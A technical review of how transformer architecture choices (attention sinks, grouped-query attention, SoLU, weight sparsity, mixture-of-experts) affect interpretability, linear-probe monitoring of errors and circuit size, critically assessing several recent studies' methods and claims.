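Sinks matter more than extreme activations to someone reading attention maps. Zuhri and colleagues call softpick's maps more legible because 99% of the attention weights in the 340-million-parameter model were exactly zero, and an inactive head produces a blank map. They did not test whether people or programs draw better conclusions from these maps. Gating could make maps more misleading. The average gate value in the best model of Qiu and colleagues was 0.116, so a head might give a token 80% of its attention while the gate suppresses most of the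 information from that token. An analyst would have to read the gate values along with the map. The evidence that sparse attention helps circuit analysis is stronger. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that circuits became orders of magnitude smaller after further training made attention sparse. They shrank because there were fewer connections to trace, not because sinks were removed.

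## Do released models differ in how much a monitor can read?

Developers have to monitor finished models, which differ from one another in many ways at once. Two 2026 studies report large differences between released models and attribute them to architecture. One tests how well a linear probe can detect that a model is getting a token wrong, and the other counts how many attention heads an analyst has to remove to break a behaviour. Both measurements are useful, but neither study isolates architecture as the cause.

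### Errors that output confidence misses

When a model gives its top choice a low probability, that choice is often wrong, so a monitor can catch some errors from the output probabilities alone. A probe on the activations is worth adding only if it finds errors that output confidence misses. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) therefore defines observability as how well a linear probe predicts a model's loss on each token beyond what output confidence and activation norm explain. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

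Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 at two positions in a text. At the first position, that token is correct and the loss is 0.11. At the second, the correct token has a probability of only 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. Output confidence is the same at both positions, so a monitor needs some other signal to tell them apart.

The measurement has four steps:

1. For each token of Wikipedia text, record the loss, the highest output probability and the length of the activation vector at a chosen layer.
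2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from the other two numbers, and label each token by whether its actual loss is above the prediction.
3. Train a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations.
4. On new text, compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing from both what the two controls explain.

With a single control z, the correlation in the last step is

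(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where x is the probe's score and y is the loss. If x and y have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, the result is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64 ≈ 0.22.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, controlling for confidence and activation norm lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, and all of the drop came from confidence. Across 14 models, the two controls removed 60% of the correlation on average, so a probe's raw score can greatly overstate what it adds beyond them.

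The last layer might still reveal more than the top probability does, so Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from that layer's activations and added its predictions as a third control. At GPT-2's best layer, 0.140 of the correlation remained, which suggests that the middle of the network holds some information about errors that the output doesn't reveal.

It is hard to say how much, because the small network can miss information in the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, using the small network as the third control cut the correlation from 0.240 to 0.137. Replacing it with entropy, a measure of how evenly the output probabilities are spread, cut the correlation to 0.103. Entropy depends only on the output, so the small network evidently missed some of what the output reveals.

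### The gap among the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of research models that share their training data, tokenizer and type of optimiser, which makes them easier to compare than most released models. Carmichael measured eight sizes, plus a second 1.4B model trained on a version of the data without duplicates:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Observability | With last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
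| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, no duplicates | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38. Retraining the probe from different random starts changed the scores by far less than the gap between the two groups. No layer of the low-scoring models scored much higher, and nonlinear probes helped only slightly.

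The two lowest-scoring models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, but this may be a coincidence. Carmichael reports p = 1/28 ≈ 0.036 because, of the 28 possible pairs among the eight sizes, this pair has the largest gap from the other six. The two lowest scores always give the largest gap, so anyone who groups those models after seeing the data will get 1/28. The match in layers and heads is more informative. Only two of the 28 pairs match on both (the other is 2.8B and 6.9B), so the two lowest models would do so by chance one time in 14. If a shared width or head size would also have counted as an explanation, 10 of the 28 pairs would qualify.

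The second 1.4B model is better evidence because it shows that the low score at that size wasn't an accident of one training run. It can't show which feature of the design matters, because no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, and the learning rate also varies with size. There is also no known reason why this combination should be worse than both smaller and larger ones.

### The signal comes and goes during training

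Carmichael also followed two Pythia models of the same width through training:

| Training step | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The 1B and 1.4B models both had a strong signal early in training, so the 1.4B architecture can represent it. By the end of training, the 1.4B model had lost most of the signal, even though it predicted text better than the 1B model, with a perplexity of 18.4 against 20.6. Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether training preserves or erases the signal, and proposes "signal engineering", which means training models to keep such signals readable.

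Another reason for caution is that a model's classification can depend on when training stops. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as collapsed and scores from about 0.21 as healthy. By the scores in the table, both models would count as collapsed if training had stopped at step 16,000, and both would count as healthy if it had stopped at step 64,000. The 1.4B model's last two scores are both low, so it may have settled, but the 1B model's score rose from 0.206 to 0.246 over the same period. Without repeated training runs, nobody knows how much of the final gap would recur.

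### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

Models from different developers show similar gaps. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093. Qwen2.5 3B, which is about the same size as Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.263, and every Qwen2.5 model from 0.5B to 32B scored between 0.21 and 0.28.

Models of the same shape can score very differently. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet Mistral scored 0.313, more than three times Llama's score. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M both have 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024, but GPT-2 Medium scored 0.290 and Pythia-410M scored 0.105. So the number of layers and heads alone doesn't determine observability. The cause could be the training recipe or some other part of the architecture, such as the positional encoding, which differs between GPT-2 and Pythia. Carmichael describes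 the comparisons across developers as observational and bases the causal claim on Pythia alone.

A low score may also mean that the probe's training failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.191 on general web text, but one trained directly on the web text scored −0.029 there, so the signal was present and the second probe's training missed it. Too little training text can also lower the score. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about 0.15 when the probe had up to 450 training tokens per activation coordinate, and 0.215 when it had 600. At the low settings, probes with different random starts agreed closely, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The usual setting for other models was 350. Carmichael reports that the low-scoring models had enough training text, but the paper includes a full test of different amounts only for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

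### How many extra errors does the probe catch?

To test how useful observability is in practice, Carmichael had a confidence monitor and the probe each flag 20% of tokens. Carmichael counted any token with a loss above the median as an error, so half of all tokens were errors. In GPT-2, the probe caught errors that the confidence monitor missed, and these made up 14.9% of all errors.

A monitor that flagged tokens at random would have added 13.0% of all errors to those the confidence monitor caught. It would flag 20% of the errors, and the confidence monitor must already catch about 35% of those, since 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The probe therefore beats random flagging by about two percentage points.

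The gap between models is also small on this measure. The probe caught 14.5% of errors in Mistral 7B, 13.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, 12.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.6% in Llama 3.2 3B. The relative gap is larger when each monitor flags only 5% of tokens. At that level, the probe caught 7.3% of errors in Mistral, 5.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% in Llama 3.2 3B.

On question answering, the probes caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of wrong answers in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Carmichael did not compute how many random flagging would catch, so these figures may be no better than chance. On confidently stated falsehoods, which a safety monitor would most need to catch, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

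### Grouped-query attention and circuit size

The second study asks about circuits instead of probes. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. A model that generates text has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and n sets of keys and values, each set serves r = h/n query heads, and query head i computes

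softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

Here d is the head's dimension, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values, so query heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models had three tasks:

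- Names: finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands something to the other person. The measure is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
- Repetition: after a random sequence that contains A followed by B, predict B when A appears again.
- Facts: complete statements such as "The capital of France is".

Venkatesh removed heads by setting their values to zero, so they added nothing to the residual stream. Venkatesh first ranked the heads by how much removing each one hurt the model's performance on the task, then removed them in that order until 80% of that performance was gone. If this took only a few heads, an analyst has few components to study.

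| Model | Names | Repetition | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh also gives a count of eight on facts elsewhere in the paper.)

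Venkatesh's explanation is that shared values create a bottleneck, because removing one set disables every query head that depends on it. Most leading models now share keys and values in some way, so they would be easier to analyse if the explanation is right.

But the counts are hard to compare, because one removal disables one query head in Pythia and six or seven in Qwen. Counted in query heads, the names task takes six or seven in Qwen and only two to five in Pythia. For repetition, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Counted this way, Qwen keeps a clear advantage only on facts. An analyst might reasonably treat a shared set of values as one component, but would still have to explain each query head's own attention pattern.

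### What does removing a layer-0 head break?

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on what the first one adds to the residual stream, so damaging a head there may ruin the model's handling of text in general. If the model then fails on names and facts, that doesn't show that the head specifically handles them.

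Venkatesh checked for general damage by removing heads from the middle layers, which did no harm. Removing other heads in layer 0 would be a better control, as would testing whether the damaged model can still predict ordinary text.

Tests of that kind on other models give reason to worry. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four layer-0 heads cut recall accuracy from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing all 16 heads in the layer cut accuracy to 13% and raised the loss to 3.96. Recall accuracy alone would not have shown that the second removal also did much more damage to the model's general performance.

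*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) measured how well OLMo 1B, an open model, could continue sequences such as the days of the week after some of its attention heads were removed. Removing the five heads that looked most relevant to the task lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points, while removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Most of the apparent effect of the chosen heads could therefore come from the layer they were in.

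Qwen's layer 0 also seems unusually fragile. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that storing keys and values as 8-bit numbers raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.31 to 78.2. Keeping only layer 0 at higher precision brought it back to 6.59. The paper links the problem to the large constants that Qwen adds to its keys. A model based on Llama 3.1, which has no such constants but does share keys and values among attention heads (grouped-query attention), lost only 1.4 points on a 500-problem test, so sharing them is not enough to cause the problem. The Qwen result shows that damage to layer 0 can ruin the model's predictions on text in general, although rounding values is not the same as setting them to zero.

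General damage would also explain why the same Qwen heads mattered for easy and hard facts, since a broken model fails on both. Venkatesh instead interprets this overlap as stability, which a monitor would need. Other evidence suggests that heads for specific tasks lie elsewhere in Qwen. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) searched Qwen2.5-1.5B for heads that select the right answer from a list of options, and found the best ones in layers 16 to 22 of 28.

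This objection applies less to the smallest Qwen model. Its critical head is in layer 23 for names and layer 4 for facts, and removing all of layer 0 cut its accuracy on facts by only 36%.

### Architecture or training recipe?

Even with better controls, the comparison would not isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. Qwen and Pythia also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts differed too, with questions and answers for Qwen and plain sentences for Pythia. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

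Models with the same kind of attention can still differ a great deal in how concentrated their circuits are. OLMo 1B and Pythia-1B both give each query head its own keys and values. Xu found that removing two heads from OLMo eliminated almost all of its ability to repeat sequences, while doing the same in Pythia took removing about six. If this comparison is sound, a circuit can be highly concentrated without grouped-query attention. It is a weak test, though, because OLMo got only 1% of these predictions right before any heads were removed.

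The two models also handle the names task differently. In Xu's companion paper, removing the heads that attend to the previous token cut Pythia-1B's accuracy by 82 points and raised OLMo's by 6. An analyst who has worked out one model's circuit therefore can't assume that the other model uses it too.

### Do the results recur in new training runs?

Neither study retrained its models from new random starts. Carmichael used several random seeds for each probe, which shows the measurement is repeatable on one set of trained weights. Another training run could give different weights and a different score. The second Pythia-1.4B model comes closest to a replication.

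Xu has evidence on circuits from six training runs of the 51-million-parameter model, which used different seeds but the same architecture, data and task. In one run, the four heads that stood out were all in layer 0. In the other five, the heads that stood out were in the last three of the model's eight layers. The number of these heads varied less, from four to six per run. If larger models behave the same way, a difference in circuit size between two architectures might be repeatable, but a circuit's layer might not be. That would weaken Venkatesh's suggestion that Qwen's circuits move to layer 0 above a certain size, which rests on one training run per size.

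The head counts are uncertain because the selection method missed some of the heads that mattered in the second run. Removing the four heads that stood out in that run cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing the layer-0 heads identified in the first run's circuit lowered it just as much.

### Small circuits and readable errors are different properties

One might expect a model with small circuits to be easier to monitor with probes as well. The two studies suggest otherwise, because both kinds of attention occur at both levels of observability:

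| | Observability above 0.2 | Observability near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | GPT-2, Pythia-1B | Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B |
| Grouped-query attention | Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are the clearest case because they have the same shape and both use grouped-query attention. This kind of attention may affect circuits, but it neither guarantees nor prevents a readable error signal.

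Within Pythia, the two measures even give opposite results. The 160M model has the highest observability in the family and the largest circuit for facts. The 1.4B model has the lowest observability of the three that both studies cover, and the smallest circuit for names. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a developer can't substitute one measure for the other.

Removing attention heads shows what a behaviour depends on, while a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. A model could pass a name through a single head and still not linearly encode whether its answer was wrong.

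### Training runs that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether depth or the number of heads affects observability by varying the Pythia recipe. A width of 2,048 can be divided into 8 heads of 256 dimensions or 16 heads of 128 without changing the number of parameters. Training both versions with 16 layers and with 24 gives four designs, two of which match Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B. Both 16-head designs should score low if the number of heads is responsible, and both 24-layer designs should score low if depth is. If only the combination matters, one design should score differently from the other three.

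Every design would need the same learning rate and perhaps five training seeds. The researchers should fix the threshold for a collapse in advance and average the scores over several late checkpoints, because a single checkpoint can be misleading. A first step that takes less compute is to run Carmichael's probe on the extra training runs of Pythia-410M that are already public. If the probe scores above 0.2 on some of them, the shape of the network can't be the whole explanation.

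A test of grouped-query attention needs pairs of models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values. Sharing removes some parameters, which slightly wider feed-forward layers could replace. Researchers would then remove the output of one query head at a time in both models, so that the counts are comparable, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layer. They would also need to measure the loss on ordinary text after each removal. If sharing concentrates circuits, the grouped model should fail at the task after fewer removals than the other model, without getting worse at everything else.

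Running the observability probe on the same pairs would take little extra work and show directly whether sharing keys and values affects the error signal. The first models could be small, because the probe already finds a clear signal in GPT-2 at 124 million parameters.

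## Do sparse activations, weights or experts make components interpretable?

Developers adopted grouped-query attention to save memory, so if it makes circuits smaller, that is a side effect. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately redesigned a transformer so that people could read its neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another, so that only a few are strongly active at once. Later designs limit the connections between components, or the number of components that process each token. All of these are forms of sparsity, meaning that most of the numbers in some part of the network are zero or close to it.

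### An activation function for readable neurons

The GELU function, which many transformers use, is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values then suppress small ones:

- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)
- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0)
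- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

A feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training therefore favors giving important features their own neurons.

Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. We would expect this loss if superposition lets a network store useful features that it otherwise has no room for. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU restored performance, so that models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

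Members of the team read the text that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They judged 60 neurons from each model, spending a minute or two on each, and called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of about five neurons, which could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU doesn't account for all of the improvement.

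### Where the other features went

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's average from each entry and rescales the result to a standard length. Suppose a weak feature spreads over two of four neurons as (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks it to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give for the much stronger pattern (4, 4, 0, 0). The next matrix receives the feature at full strength, while an analyst who reads the neurons before normalisation sees only small values.

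Elhage and colleagues concluded that the SoLU activation function probably makes some features easier to read by hiding others. They found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand, and weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after normalisation than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron.

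Elhage and colleagues later added a note to *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of readability, because it covers only strong activations. A neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, and SoLU with normalisation encourages this pattern. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) describes how Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a one-layer transformer.

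If a sparse design prevents superposition, the overlap of features, in one part of a network, the network may store fewer features and perform worse, or it may overlap them somewhere the design doesn't restrict. SoLU had the first effect without normalisation and apparently the second with it. A fair test of a sparse design therefore has to measure performance and look for overlap outside the components that became readable.

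### Holding most weights at zero

Even if every neuron had one meaning, its connections might still be hard to follow. Features share the residual stream, so a trained network has many "interference weights", which link unrelated components and do nothing useful. The online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that setting most weights to zero is a straightforward way to prevent them, but "at a terrible cost" in training.

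In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the number of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

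Whether a weight is zero depends on the choice of axes, so weight sparsity gives even the residual stream a privileged basis. Each neuron can read only a few of the stream's coordinates, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. The algorithm learns an on/off switch for each neuron, attention channel, and residual stream coordinate that a layer reads or writes. It penalizes each component left on and fixes the others at their average values over the training text.

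At equal task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same general prediction loss. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### A circuit that closes a string

One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works like this:

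1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the value to the end of the string, where a positive number favours a double quote and a negative one a single quote.

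Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. Softmax gives the quote a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94.

An analyst can predict mistakes from a mechanism this explicit. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The team therefore expected the model to misclassify long nested lists as flat. The model made this error even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for oversight, because a failure predicted from the mechanism also occurred in ordinary models.

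Most of the model is less cleanly organized than these circuits. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and the components left out of its description have another 1,217. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, so some superposition remained.

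### What it costs, and how to reach ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying full blocks of numbers, and that speed is wasted when zeros are scattered among the weights. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

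One team tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing four-layer dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with a pair of maps at each layer, called a bridge, to translate activations in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation and good predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The team then changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a very small model.

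In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, instead of training a sparse model. Each intermediate coordinate then depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs. When replacing a single matrix, the method matched the accuracy of other replacement methods with less than 1% of their data. The largest test replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, and replacing all the attention and feed-forward matrices has worked only in the smallest GPT-2. If the method scales, developers will have less reason to train sparse models.

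Ordinary neurons may also be more useful for interpretation than commonly thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons in language models give as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Does pruning find circuits that weren't there?

A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model computes the answer in the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories. On two of three tasks, their circuits were smaller than a dense model's. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

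Drori then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. The algorithm can evidently create a new behaviour by choosing which nodes to switch off.

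Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one circuit, a node signalled the gender of the first name in the sentence, but in the full model that node's final activation didn't depend on the name. Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", always with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none.

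One cause is normalisation, as in SoLU. Pruning leaves fewer components writing to the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies what remains, and a small contribution can decide the answer. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's scale, the circuits became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's main experiments also set removed components to zero, which may be less faithful than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. The reverse test and the bracket prediction by Gao and colleagues are evidence that their circuits do exist in the full model. The 16-fold figure is less certain because nobody has checked whether the gap survives a stricter pruning method.

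### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests individual weights without pruning. It removes a single weight from a feed-forward layer and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule is that the current token is "import" or "from".

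A rule's score comes from two tests, one that restores the weight only where the rule applies and one that restores it only where the rule doesn't. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the first test recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise only to 0.0009, the second test recovers 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, so here it is 90%. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

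| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models allow the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. With ten texts, the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. But single weights in the dense models rarely have much effect on the loss, which makes any rule for them harder to confirm. The difference may therefore partly reflect how much each weight affects the loss rather than how clear its role is.

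The exact rates also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, although the four models being compared ranked in the same order with all four rule-writing models the researchers tried. Most rules concern a single token. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes. About 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable rule.

### How a mixture of experts works

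A mixture-of-experts model keeps its weight matrices dense but uses only some of them for each token. In place of one feed-forward network, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. The router multiplies the token's activation vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

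y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer outputs 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x), though some models first rescale the two weights to sum to one. Training usually also encourages the router to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise it would send most of them to a few experts. Except in designs that assign capabilities to particular experts, nobody decides in advance what each expert does.

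Developers use mixture-of-experts models because they add parameters without adding much computation per token. The design might also reduce superposition, since features in different experts needn't share neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this on toy models that compress 100 features and then reconstruct them. The dense model had 20 hidden dimensions, and the mixture models divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts held fewer features per dimension.

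The dense model's greater superposition let it store more features in total than the mixtures, and its reconstruction error was lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The three mixtures each activated between a fifth and a quarter of their experts, so comparing them shows an effect of dividing the network more finely rather than of using a smaller part of it. When Chaudhari and colleagues call a mixture "more monosemantic", they mean that its features overlap less, though those features might still not line up with neurons.

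### What a one-neuron probe measures

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied neurons in 12 released models using 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, programming languages and pieces of LaTeX. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a probe on only the top k neurons, with k from 1 to 64.

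If a probe that reads one neuron (k = 1) works as well as one that reads 64, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often gave nearly the best possible score, while dense models usually needed more. The neuron may still respond to other concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to both LaTeX and German would detect LaTeX perfectly on any test without German text.

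The most useful comparison is between two OLMo models. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts, has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token, while the dense OLMo-7B uses all 7 billion. The mixture did clearly better when probes could read only one neuron. Parameter count can't explain this advantage, because the mixture has no more parameters in total and uses fewer for each token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing is the main cause, noting that mixtures with sparser routing scored higher.

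However, their method also favours mixtures, because they kept the best result from any layer and, in mixtures, from any expert. Mixtures typically have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, so the search has many more chances to find a good neuron by luck. The same problem affects the trend among mixtures, because models with sparser routing tend to have more experts. Equal parameter counts don't prevent this, since the same number of parameters can make up many narrow experts or one wide network.

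The probes also covered only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert. That is reasonable for describing what the expert does, but it makes the neuron look more useful to a monitor than it is. If the router spreads a concept evenly over ten experts, a neuron that detects the concept perfectly within one expert can detect only a tenth of the cases. To cover them all, a monitor would need to find such a neuron in each expert and combine the ten.

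Herbst and colleagues have largely ruled out parameter count as the explanation for their result, but not the number of neurons, how many of them were searched, or differences in how the two models were trained. Researchers could separate these explanations by training several models on the same text with the same total number of neurons, changing only how many experts are active. They would then score the probes on every token and search the same number of neurons in each model.

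### What do experts specialise in?

If an expert's neurons are interpretable and the router sends it related tokens, an analyst could perhaps describe the whole expert in a sentence. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write such descriptions for every expert in selected layers of three models. Another language model then used each description to distinguish text that activated the expert from text that activated other experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The experts seemed to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. When the team wrote new prompts to match a description, the expert was usually among the layer's top contributors to the predicted word. In 80% of control prompts, the router didn't select that expert at all.

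Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same model. For each expert in one layer of OLMoE and one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 topics. An expert's 20 features covered an average of 10.8 topics in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with one topic for an expert with a single subject and about 16.6 for a random selection of features.

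Experts may combine unrelated topics for the same reason that neurons do. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. The pressure to spread tokens evenly also encourages this mixing, because a batch of text on one subject has to be divided among many experts. Superposition may therefore move from neurons to experts, so that individual neurons are interpretable but the expert as a whole has no single meaning.

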